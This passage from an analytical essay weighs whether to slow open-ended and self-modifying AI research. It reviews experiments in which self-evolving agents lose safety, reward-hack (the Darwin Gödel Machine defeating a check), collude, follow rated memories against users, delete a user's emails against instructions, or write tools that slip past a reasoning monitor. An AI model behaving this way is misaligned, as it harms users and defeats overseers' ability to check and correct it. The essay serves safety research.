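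Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that this difficulty is mathematical and permanent. His argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He treats self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next, and applies the theorem to the property of staying safe under that rule. It follows that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system known to be safe now will be safe after its next change.

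This single-author preprint gives less support to the second premise than its title suggests. The result is about an algorithm that has to work for every possible system. Developers can still prove things about a particular system, or allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such restrictions and regards them as sacrifices because they limit how the system can change. Rice's theorem also applies to general-purpose programs that never modify themselves, so the problem isn't specific to open-ended ones. And if a theorem rules out a general method for certifying all future versions of a system, delaying the research until such a method exists would amount to a permanent ban.

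### A toy example of keeping up

Some made-up numbers help to show what sort of restriction the certification argument supports. They are only an illustration and don't model any real system. Suppose that an observer who has studied the first $t$ artifacts predicts artifact $T$ with a loss of

$$\ell(t,T)=T-t.$$

This toy system is open-ended as Hughes and colleagues define the term. Once the observer stops studying, later artifacts are always harder to predict, but more study makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

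Suppose an inspector checks the system only once, at step 10. The inspector's loss is 1 for artifact 11, 10 for artifact 20 and 90 for artifact 100. A second inspector, who studies every artifact as it appears, has a loss of 1 for the next one, whether that is artifact 11 or artifact 10,001. The system is equally novel in both cases, and the losses differ because only the second inspector kept studying it.

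If an overseer can study only a fixed fraction of what the system produces, the loss keeps growing and eventually becomes large. An overseer who studies half of the output has studied $n/2$ artifacts by step $n$, so the loss for artifact $n$ is $n/2$, which is 10 at step 20 and 500 at step 1,000. If the overseer studies 90 per cent, the loss grows more slowly, at $n/10$, but still reaches 100 at step 1,000.

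But the overseer who can keep up with only half the output could keep up with all of it if the system ran at half speed from the start. The example therefore supports limiting production to the rate at which people can understand the products, which is a much weaker measure than a pause. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "oversight loss" for what happens when capability compounds faster than people can supervise it. The budgets that Sheth and colleagues suggest would similarly limit how far or how fast successive artifacts can change.

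All of this relies on learnability, which gives defenders of open-endedness a fair reply to the charge of unpredictability. The artifacts are surprising, but someone who studies them gets better at predicting what comes next. Hughes and colleagues add that a system is useful only if people can understand its products, so its designers have their own reasons to keep it understandable. They also note that forgetting limits this learning. A person who reads ever more difficult Wikipedia articles will eventually start to forget the early ones, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. After that point, studying more of the system's past artifacts no longer improves prediction, and even a diligent overseer falls behind.

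The toy example also assumes that every artifact takes equally long to study. Suppose instead that artifact $n$ takes $n$ hours. Someone with a 40-hour week needs one week for artifact 40 and ten weeks for artifact 400. The permitted speed keeps falling until the rate limit is close to a halt. Better interpretability tools could prevent this by cutting the time each artifact takes. Hughes and colleagues see some hope in automated interpretability, although they note that a tool that kept pace with an open-ended system would have to be able to explain practically anything.

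Understanding a system is also different from being able to direct it. Hughes and colleagues treat guidance as a separate problem, partly because open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to modify. In the toy example, even an overseer who keeps up perfectly still has a loss of 1 on the next artifact. If one artifact could do irreversible damage, studying it afterwards would be too late. Ecoffet and colleagues pose the research problem of finding the desirable parts of a search space without ever trying the catastrophic ones. Until someone solves it, a rate limit makes most sense for systems that run in isolation, where people can undo mistakes.

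### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues make the broader claim that open-ended AI faces an "Impossible Triangle" of speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They call this trade-off structural, but they offer a diagram and an example instead of a proof, and they don't say how to measure speed, novelty or safety.

OpenClaw, for example, reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, while its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Popular new software often grows quickly and has security problems, and without a comparable registry that grew more slowly, nobody can tell how many of these vulnerabilities resulted from the speed of growth. The number of users or skills also doesn't measure novelty.

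A modest version of the trade-off does follow from the idea of keeping up. Suppose a system produces $r$ artifacts a week, each takes $c$ hours to study, and the overseers have $H$ hours between them. They can study everything only if

$$r\,c\le H.$$

More novel artifacts presumably take longer to understand, so $c$ rises with novelty. If $H$ is fixed, a faster system must therefore produce less novel artifacts, or some of its output will go unstudied. But $H$ can grow over time, and better tools can reduce $c$. A developer who has been careless about oversight could probably improve speed, novelty and safety together. The trade-off is strict only for a developer who already makes the best possible use of the available overseers and tools.

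Sheth and colleagues draw a mild conclusion from the trade-off between speed, novelty and safety. They want developers to state openly how they balance the three, and they would allow much more freedom in art or games than in drug discovery or robotics. They say the trade-off is no reason to limit creativity broadly until people fully understand safety.

### How much of the opacity is new

Clune expects an AI-generating algorithm to produce something harder to understand than an AI that people build piece by piece, because people learn what a machine's parts do as they assemble it. Ecoffet and colleagues note that researchers usually fit interpretability methods to particular neural network architectures, and often have to do much of the analysis by hand. If a search invented its own architectures, researchers could have to start again each time. Ecoffet and colleagues point to the brain,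 which evolution produced and neuroscientists still haven't reverse-engineered.

Clune then partly retracts this point. He writes that the neural networks of 2019 were already black boxes, even though they were tiny compared with what general AI would probably need. Once networks are large enough, they may be so hard to understand that some extra obscurity makes no practical difference. This is a serious objection to singling out open-endedness, because if nobody can understand a conventional frontier model, critics have to show that an open-ended system is worse in some way that matters.

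Timing may be one reason open-ended systems are harder to steer. Clune expects people to work out eventually how artificial brains function, but says that this could take years and that, for safety, it matters most to understand AI around the time it becomes very powerful. An open-ended system can keep changing while researchers study it, unlike a frozen model. Sheth and colleagues add that open-ended runs are hard to reproduce and that small early changes can cascade. This undermines the standard practice of investigating a fault by changing one thing, running the system again and comparing the results.

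However, current systems don't fit this picture very well. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only Python code, so a programmer can read every change and trace an agent's ancestors in the archive. Nobody can read the weights of the language model inside it that way. The objection about invented architectures would become much more pressing if such agents began to design and train their own models.

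### Steering by selection

A designer who can't specify the result of a search can still choose what it keeps. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this on agents learning tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 dull variations, such as collecting a slightly different amount of wood, and 1,023 tasks the agent could not do. A language model, given plain English instructions, judged which tasks people would find interesting. The system then made the tasks it judged dull a thousand times less likely to come up in training.

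Agents trained on randomly drawn tasks learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks, while agents that concentrated on whatever they were currently getting better at learned 9. Adding the language model's judgements of interest raised this to 14, so a fairly crude instruction changed where the search went. The test was easy, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and most of the dull ones were plainly repetitive. The instruction also steered the search towards interest rather than safety. Zhang and colleagues expect that a system optimised hard against such a judge would find ways to exploit it, and they suggest regularly correcting the judge with human feedback.

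*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies different eligibility rules to the same archive of agents and finds that selection determines whether a safety failure stays active.

Selective breeding can change animals that did not evolve to be convenient for humans. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that people bred wolves into dogs, and that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Their paper also describes two failures. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia devastated local wildlife without solving the problem they were brought in to solve.

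The fox breeders chose the parents of every generation and could see how each animal behaved before they bred from it. Once the bees and the toads were loose, nobody chose which ones bred. An open-ended search inside a laboratory is roughly like the fox farm, because people decide which agents go on to the next round. A self-evolving agent that rewrites its own instructions on thousands of users' computers is much more like the toads.

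## What experiments on self-modifying agents show about loss of alignment

Since 2025, several groups have let AI agents change themselves and compared them with their earlier versions, or with agents that couldn't change. Researchers therefore no longer have to rely on analogies with animal breeding. In most of these experiments, the agents became more willing to do harmful things, even when they had learned only from harmless tasks. This supports the second premise, but some of the headline figures make the effect look larger than it is, and hardly any of the experiments involve open-ended search.

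### What agents learn from harmless work

The simplest self-modifying agent keeps notes. After each task it writes down what worked, and it looks up the relevant notes when it gets a similar task. The weights of its language model never change.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven language models. They had the agents build up notes from harmless web or household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. On one web benchmark, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks.

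A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 51 per cent with the notes and 38 per cent with the extra instructions, which was close to its starting rate. The content of the notes therefore seems to matter. They describe how to complete tasks but rarely when to stop, and giving the agent more of them at once made its behaviour worse.

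Some of the increase reflects competence rather than willingness. Zhao and colleagues examined cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that some notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. In these cases, the agent had looked safe earlier because it couldn't finish the task. They made up 18 to 39 per cent of the cases that turned unsafe in the household test, depending on the model, and at most 17 per cent in the web test.

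In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a much larger change in a coding agent that runs on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malicious code before it drew up strategies from three rounds of software repair, and 54.4 per cent afterwards. The share of requests that succeeded rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, because in the remaining quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

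### Changes to weights, workflows and tools

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for self-modification that goes wrong, and they looked for it in other kinds of self-modification besides changes to memory. In one method, Absolute Zero, a language model invents coding problems, solves them, and trains itself on the results. All four models the researchers tested became less safe, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. When they repeated the training with two of the smaller models, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

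Some of the Absolute Zero models started as base models, which haven't had the usual assistant training, so they had little alignment to lose. SEAgent is a better test because the original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. It operates a computer and trains on tasks chosen to address its recent failures. After this training, it carried out the harmful instructions and clicked on the phishing sites.

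In another experiment, an optimiser called AFlow redesigned the sequence of steps that an agent uses to write code. It replaced a single attempt with three independent attempts and a final step that chose among them. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, although nothing about the new workflow looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the final step tended to choose detailed answers, so it could pick working malware over a harmless imitation. The language model hadn't changed. Even before the redesign, the agent produced harmful code for more than half of the requests.

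The two experiments on tools had alarming results, but they are weaker evidence of loss of alignment because neither measured how safely the agents behaved at the start. The agents might have been just as unsafe then. Across eight models, agents created and reused tools unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases. Shao and colleagues also planted malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious model rejected only 7.28 per cent of the projects. When told to assess each project's safety first, it rejected 69.0 per cent, which suggests that it mostly hadn't been checking for malicious code before.

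### When breaking the rules pays

Reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want, is a familiar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning. Self-modifying agents do it too. Zhang and colleagues report that the Darwin Gödel Machine once raised its score by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect. The machine's fixed rule for picking parents offers limited protection if an agent can manipulate the score the rule depends on.

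Agents can learn similar tricks after release. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory contained past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good ratings, against the interests of the people they were supposed to serve. They never did so without the memories. The experiment shows how easily a bad record can mislead an agent, but because the researchers wrote the memories, it doesn't show how often agents acquire such a record.

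In another experiment, an agent built up its own record over 100 simulated rounds of customer service. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed at round 60.

Self-modification mainly changes when reward hacking happens. If a model learns to hack its reward during training, developers have a chance to catch the problem before release. A self-modifying agent can learn to do this after release, from experience that nobody selected or checked.

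Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that experience of which choices earn rewards can overturn alignment training quite quickly. They trained small models to use a coding tool for mathematics, then gave them easy problems that they could solve without it. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each prompt included a record of earlier choices and rewards. One version had earned a bonus for using the tool in training. After five rounds, its tool use on hard problems had fallen from 57.3 to 17.2 per cent, and its accuracy on them from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent.

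Han and colleagues describe this as drift towards self-interest, but their own reward scheme suggests a different explanation. Using the tool cost 0.7 points and reasoning without it cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth its extra cost if it raised the chance of a correct answer by

$$\frac{0.5}{1.2}\approx 42 \text{ points (easy)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{0.5}{5}=10 \text{ points (hard)}.$$

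The model learned to skip the tool on easy problems, where doing so made sense, but it also skipped it on hard ones. By the end, it was avoiding about 0.2 points per hard problem in deductions for tool use but losing about 0.7 in correct answers. A self-interested agent should have scored higher. The model looks more like an agent that learned the wrong lesson from a narrow set of examples.

The model's tool use fell by 16 points in the first round and by 4 to 9 points in each later one. Most of the decline came early and there was no sudden collapse, so "tipping" isn't quite the right word for these results either.

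A second experiment shows agents drifting towards whichever behaviour succeeds, including good behaviour. Eight agents chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did. Han and colleagues had trained some versions of the agents not to collude. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged the other agents, and collusion increased despite the training. When six or eight were needed, collusion fell after early failures, often to near zero by the third round.

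Alignment training held up better in a bargaining game where each agent's assigned role was to push a number up or down. Over six rounds, a model trained to keep to its role rarely broke it, while the untrained version and GPT-4.1-mini broke theirs more and more often. The effects of training can evidently last through some kinds of experience, although six rounds is a short test.

### How large the effect is

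*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with a twin that could not change itself, because a simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether an agent would have failed anyway. Both worked as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to that person's email, calendar, finances and health records. The self-modifying agents could change their instructions, memory procedures or tools, one kind at a time. They had ordinary reasons to change, such as feedback asking for more complete answers. The danger was that a habit useful in one task, such as gathering every relevant record, might later expose private information to the wrong person.

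The self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 43.9 per cent, and their twins failed none. But Das and colleagues had repeatedly rewritten the tasks to find ones on which the changed agent failed and its twin stayed safe. They acknowledge that the resulting cases may not be representative.

The results for all the tasks that the search tried are more informative.

| Result on a candidate task | Number of tasks |
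|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the self-modifying agent failed | 514 |
| Only the unchanged twin failed | 242 |
| Neither failed | 2,088 |

The self-modifying agents failed on 32 per cent of these tasks and their twins on 24 per cent. More than half of the self-modifying agents' failures were on tasks where their twins also failed. Self-modification still made failure about a third more likely, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The eight-point gap may overstate the difference in everyday use, because the search favoured tasks that would produce such a gap.

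Weak models account for some of the harm, but probably not all of it. In the 720 selected tests, the failure rate was 60.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5, 40.8 per cent for Grok 4.3 and 30.0 per cent for GPT 5.6 Luna. Kimi K2.5 was also the judge, so small differences are hard to trust. In Zhao and colleagues' web test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 started safest and deteriorated least in absolute terms. In their household test, though, its rate of harmful success rose by about nine points, more than most other models' rates did.

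How the damage builds up over time is even less clear. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that a 1 per cent loss of safety per generation would compound to a 40 per cent loss after 50 generations. The arithmetic is correct ($0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$), but it assumes that every generation loses the same proportion. The experiments show several patterns. Shao and colleagues saw a gradual decline during self-training and a sudden one in customer service. Zhao and colleagues saw harmful behaviour rise sharply and then level off, although it got worse again in runs of more than 800 steps.

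### Drift without self-modification

Some agents go wrong during long runs without modifying themselves. Sheth and colleagues cite a San Francisco Standard story about an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails. The user had told it to ask before acting, but the agent had filled its working memory, and the process that compressed the memory discarded the instruction. The user then couldn't stop it remotely. This is an anecdote, and even if every detail is right, it describes an agent losing an instruction, which could happen to any agent that runs for long enough with limited memory.

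The other OpenClaw story, about an agent that added instructions to its own configuration file, does involve self-modification, but the evidence for it is a post by CrewClaw. OpenClaw users can also install "Self-Evolve" skills that let an agent change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking. The stories are useful for deciding what to test, but they can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many agents ran without one.

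*Agent Drift* (2026) finds that groups of language-model agents can drift away from what people intended even when they have no explicit ability to modify themselves. It likens this to reward hacking, because the agents still converse fluently and complete tasks while accuracy or safety suffers. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes a similar problem in closed societies of agents. As conversations grow, new text dilutes the original safety instructions, and some agents justified helping with dangerous plans as "academic exploration". The paper attributes this to a tendency of isolated systems towards disorder, which is a loose analogy with physics. The gradual loss of earlier instructions seems enough to explain it.

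Zhao and colleagues' padding test rules out length alone as the cause in their experiment, but it doesn't clearly separate long runs from self-modification, because an agent's notes become part of its later instructions. *Agent Drift* goes further and treats shared memory as an implicit form of self-modification. By that standard, many ordinary assistants with memory modify themselves, and a policy aimed at self-modification would have to cover them too.

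### Whether open-endedness is the cause

Most of these agents were trying to do better at tasks people had set, and none of the experiments compared a search for novelty with a search for higher scores. Absolute Zero comes closest to open-endedness, because the model invents its own problems and is rewarded for finding ones it can learn from. But the paper does not compare this model with a version trained on a fixed set of problems, so its results can't show whether inventing the problems made any difference.

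Ordinary training can also weaken a model's safeguards. Das and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data had this effect. This makes it harder to single out open-ended systems, but it also suggests a narrower argument against them, that they have more chances to lose safeguards because they keep changing.

A direct test would run a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine with and without its archive and measure safety as well as coding ability. The archive could reduce safety by preserving an unsafe agent long enough to produce descendants, or improve it by preserving a cautious agent that a greedier search would have discarded. Existing experiments don't show which is more likely.

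### What safeguards cost

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* argues that evolution will tend to remove safety measures unless the score rewards them, because those measures often reduce performance. Researchers have tried several ways to add safety back in.

Shao and colleagues tried to restore alignment mostly by adding instructions. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and added an instruction to AFlow's final step to pay attention to safety. Both changes recovered only part of what the agents had lost.

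| Response to malicious coding requests | Original agent | After self-modification | With added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

A short round of safety training after self-training didn't do much better. It raised one Absolute Zero model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its score before self-training. These fixes take fairly little effort, so their limited success doesn't prove that the problem is hard to solve.

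Zhao and colleagues found that agents behaved more safely if their notes included occasions when they had refused a harmful request, but they also refused more harmless ones. Users have a good reason to switch off a safeguard that keeps blocking harmless requests.

Das and colleagues monitored the agent's written reasoning without altering the agent itself. With Kimi K2.5, their monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught around 90 per cent of the harm from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8 per cent of the harm from changed tools. One agent, for example, had written a tool that hid sensitive details only if asked to. An agent's reasoning about using such a tool can be innocent because the fault is in the tool's code.

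Apart from the comparison of eligibility rules in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, few experiments have made safety a criterion for selection. Shao and colleagues proposed scanning every new tool before an agent may keep it, but did not test this. Das and colleagues scored safety throughout but hid the scores from the agents, which received feedback only on whether they had completed their tasks.

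Das and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much performance agents would lose if self-modification were forbidden altogether. In their selected tests, agents that could change themselves completed 47.2 per cent of tasks, against 35.7 per cent for agents that couldn't. Every task also had a safe solution, so a selection rule could in principle preserve the improvement and reject the unsafe changes. We don't yet know how much of the improvement would remain under such a rule.

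## When slowing one research line leaves more time for alignment

The third premise of the argument for slowing is that alignment should come before the capability open-ended search would add. It rests on a general idea that goes back at least to 2002, when the worry was mostly about nanotechnology.

### Differential technological development

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that nobody can reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it doesn't need rare materials or big factories. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He recommended holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous, an approach he called differential technological development. For example, he argued that defences against self-replicating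 nanobots should be ready before many countries can build the nanobots.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They model it on climate policy, where low-emission technologies have moved ahead of more polluting ones. The approach requires that people can anticipate what a technology will do and can change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are "sometimes viable".

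In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg argues that a technology's dangers are easiest to foresee when they follow from a defining feature, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than chemical explosives long before anyone built them. But Soviet military censors saw no reason to stop Pyotr Ufimtsev from publishing his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, which American engineers then used for a stealth bomber. Sandberg expects general-purpose technologies to be especially hard to judge. The alleged danger of open-ended search does follow from a defining feature, since the novelty of its products makes them hard to predict. But it is also general-purpose, because the same methods can produce game levels, mathematical results or self-rewriting agents, and if Clune is right about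 sudden jumps, there may be no small steps to learn from.

Even well-informed people disagree about which technologies reduce risk. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that a missile shield looks defensive but could make its owner more willing to strike first. In 2002, Bostrom included superintelligence on his list of technologies to develop early, because it could help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would now say work on superintelligence reduces risk, although he finds it increasingly plausible that people will need superintelligence to reduce risk.

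Control over timing is also limited. The US government tried to restrict the spread of advanced encryption in the 1990s, and Sandberg attributes its failure largely to how easily algorithms and code travel. That is a discouraging precedent for holding back a search algorithm. An imperfect delay may still be worth having. Nielsen compares technology bans to the locks on his house, which are useful even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. In the first version of *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues held that changing the order in which technologies are developed can still help when a harmful one has already spread widely. That matters here because people already use self-evolving agents.

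### A model with made-up numbers

Suppose someone could control the pace of open-endedness research. A simple model illustrates when slowing it would leave alignment further ahead, though nobody has measured the quantities in the model.

Let $x$ be the pace of open-endedness research, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). Each year, other AI research adds $g$ units of capability, and open-endedness research adds $xc$ more. Alignment progress comes to $a$ units a year from other work and $xb$ from open-endedness research, since experiments on open-ended systems also teach people something about safety. Capability and alignment both start at zero, and AI becomes dangerous when capability reaches $K$. That takes $K/(g+xc)$ years, so alignment progress at the danger level is

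$$A(x)=\frac{K(a+xb)}{g+xc}.$$

To see whether a slower pace helps, take the derivative:

$$\frac{dA}{dx}=\frac{K(bg-ac)}{(g+xc)^2}.$$

Slowing helps if this is negative, which is true exactly when

$$\frac{b}{a}<\frac{c}{g}.$$

Slowing open-endedness research helps if that research supplies a larger share of capability growth than of alignment progress. Judging this requires comparing the two contributions, so it isn't enough to show only that the research adds capability or only that it teaches people something about safety.

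Take $K=100$, $g=8$, $c=2$ and $a=6$. At full speed, capability reaches the danger level in 10 years. If open-endedness research stops, it takes 12.5.

| Yearly alignment progress from open-endedness research ($b$) | Alignment at the danger level, full speed | Alignment at the danger level, research stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 80 | 75 |

Stopping open-endedness research breaks even at $b=1.5$, where it supplies a fifth of the capability growth and a fifth of the alignment progress. Below that, the extra two and a half years contribute more to alignment than the lost safety knowledge would have. Above it, stopping gives people more time but leaves them with less alignment progress overall.

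In the model, if slowing helps at all, stopping helps more, so a compromise is never the best policy. With $b=0.5$, a half-speed policy gives only 69.4. This result depends on the assumption that everything grows linearly, so it is only weak evidence about whether a rate limit would be sensible in practice.

Stopping open-endedness research would raise alignment progress by at most $c/g$, or 25 per cent with these numbers, even if the research contributed nothing to alignment. If it supplied only 0.2 of the 10 units of yearly capability growth, the limit would be about 2 per cent. Open-ended search seems to account for little of the current acceleration in AI research, so for now the gain from slowing it is probably closer to 2 per cent than 25.

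Differential technological development also includes speeding up the safer technology. With $b=0.5$, raising $a$ from 6 to 7 increases alignment progress from 65 to 75 while open-endedness research continues at full speed, the same gain as stopping that research completely. Sandberg thinks speeding up safer technology deserves more attention, partly because new funding generates excitement while threats to cut a field's funding meet resistance.

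### Displacement

The figure of 75 assumes that the capability growth from open-endedness research simply disappears when the research stops. In practice its researchers would look for other work, and many of them know how to train agents. Suppose other research replaces a fraction $d$ of the lost capability growth and adds nothing to alignment. Stopping still helps only if

$$d<\frac{ac-bg}{c(a+b)}.$$

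With $b=0.5$, the policy breaks even if other research replaces 8/13, or about 62 per cent, of the lost growth. If other research replaces half, alignment progress at the danger level is 66.7, slightly better than the 65 from leaving the field alone. If it replaces all the lost growth, alignment progress is 60, and the policy has done harm.

The maximum displacement at which the policy still helps depends heavily on $b$. Stopping helps at $b=0$ unless displacement is complete, but at $b=1$ it helps only if displacement is below about 29 per cent. A critic who concedes that open-endedness research is quite useful for safety therefore needs to be confident that its researchers won't move to other capability work.

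The policy's effect depends on where the displaced researchers go. If they replaced all the lost capability growth but also added 0.5 units a year to alignment, the result would again be 65, and the policy would have changed nothing. If most of them moved into alignment, the policy could work better than the simple model suggests. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) counts moving people and money from dangerous projects to other work as one form of slowing, alongside slowing AI in general and halting some kinds of work until they are safe.

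Opponents of a general AI pause expect it to push research underground or to countries with looser rules, starting with the least cautious researchers. This would be worse than the same amount of displacement within a laboratory, because the work would also become less safe. The risk seems real but smaller for open-endedness research, at least if ordinary AI research remained legal, because most researchers would presumably rather switch topics than move abroad.

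Grace thinks people exaggerate forces like these. She argues that they tend to assume a regulation is worthless if some dangerous project escapes it, when they should ask how large each effect is. The model's results support her point, since nearly half of the ten-point gain remains at 30 per cent displacement.

Grace also questions whether a careless rival is a good reason to hurry. In one of her models, two developers divide their effort between capability and safety. Unaligned AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety but benefits from half of the careful developer's safety work. If the careful developer puts everything into safety, its chance of finishing first drops from 50 per cent to zero. This is still its best choice, because it brings the rival halfway to full safety. Grace says the model is flawed and the answer changes with the numbers.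 The result also depends on the rival using the careful developer's safety methods, which a secretive laboratory might struggle to do if they don't suit its systems.

### Overhang

Another problem with a temporary stop is that language models and computers keep improving during it, so the postponed gains may arrive quickly once it ends. This unused potential is called a capability overhang.

If $b=0.5$ again and open-endedness research stops for five years, other research brings capability to 40 and alignment reaches 30. When the stop ends, the ten postponed units of capability arrive at once and bring it to 50. Capability then grows at the full rate of 10 a year and reaches the danger level five years later, in year 10. By then alignment has gained another 32.5 units, for a total of 62.5. Without the stop, capability would also have reached the danger level in year 10, so the stop gives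 alignment no extra time. Alignment would have reached 65, because it would have had five more years of safety lessons from open-ended systems.

If none of the postponed gains came back quickly, the same five-year stop would raise alignment progress to 69. The stop breaks even when about 62 per cent of them come back quickly, the same figure as for displacement. In the model, capability gains reduce the benefit of the stop equally whether other researchers supply them during the delay or they arrive in a rush afterwards.

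The difference is the jump in capability when the stop ends. If the stop lasts ten years, capability has reached 80 when it ends, the 20 postponed units arrive, and AI is at the danger level that same day. Opponents of a general pause worry most about this kind of jump, because it leaves people little time to see what a new system does and correct it. Releasing the gains gradually reduces the jump but doesn't necessarily increase total alignment progress. If the ten units from a five-year stop arrived evenly over the next five years, alignment progress at the danger level would still be 62.5.

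The usual argument that a general pause would create an overhang concerns hardware. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, a ten-year pause in software research would end with computers 16 times as cost-effective. For open-ended search, better language models may matter more than hardware, since they helped AlphaEvolve search far more efficiently than FunSearch. Someone who stopped work on FunSearch for a few years and then restarted it with a new model would have recovered much of the missed progress quickly.

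But some of the progress would take time, because researchers learn much about such systems by running them, so full recovery on the first day is a worst case.

### Whether alignment researchers can use the time

Extra years help alignment only if researchers can do useful work in them. Opponents of a general pause argue that alignment work depends on trying ideas on capable models, noticing what fails and trying again, and that a pause would leave researchers with old models. They point to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on and mostly did theory, much of which has been of little use for modern systems.

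This is a strong objection to a pause on all frontier AI. It is much weaker if only open-endedness research stops, because other laboratories would keep producing new models for alignment researchers to study. In the model, $a$ would be largely unaffected. Researchers would still lose experience with open-ended systems, but $b$ already includes that.

Grace argues that even a year or two of delay is valuable, partly because safety and policy work continues throughout, and because politics and public opinion can change enough to make a longer delay possible. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that growing a technology slowly gives people time to learn how dangerous it is, which is useful even before anyone finds a remedy. The paper also treats a dangerous technology as something that can become safe over time, at a rate that may fall as the technology grows, so it is better to spend the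 time while the technology is still small.

However, if alignment research becomes more productive as AI approaches the danger level, it may be better to wait and use a limited capacity for delay then. Grace finds this objection plausible but says it could go either way.

Suppose that, in the model, alignment research outside the field produces 3 units a year until capability reaches 50, and 9 a year after that. With $b=0.5$ and no slowdown, alignment progress at the danger level is still 65. Stopping open-endedness research only during the first half raises it to 66.25, while stopping it only during the second half raises it to 73.75. Both stops delay reaching the danger level by 15 months, but the later one adds seven times as much alignment progress.

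Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI as a whole. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to human-level general AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. His models favour speed because they consider only people who already exist, and a long delay could mean these people die before superintelligence can help them. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

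A late slowdown requires someone to recognize that the research is at a late stage, which may be especially difficult with open-ended systems. If the sudden jump that Clune fears is possible, there may be no obvious halfway point, and people who wait for one could miss the chance to slow down. The case for acting early rests more on this uncertainty than on how much alignment research people can do in the early years.

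### When AI speeds up both kinds of research

So far, $g$ and $a$ have depended only on human researchers. AI already does some of their work, and it may not help both kinds of research equally. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher worries that AI will accelerate programming and capability research more than alignment or governance. People would then be less prepared when AI reached any given level of capability, even if the acceleration were temporary.

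With $b=0.5$ and open-endedness research at full speed, alignment progress at the danger level is 65 in the original example. If AI doubles the pace of capability research once capability reaches 50 but speeds up alignment research by only 50%, alignment progress falls to about 57. If AI instead doubles the pace of alignment research and speeds up capability research by 50%, it rises to about 76. The difference between these two outcomes is almost twice the most that stopping open-endedness research could add in the original example.

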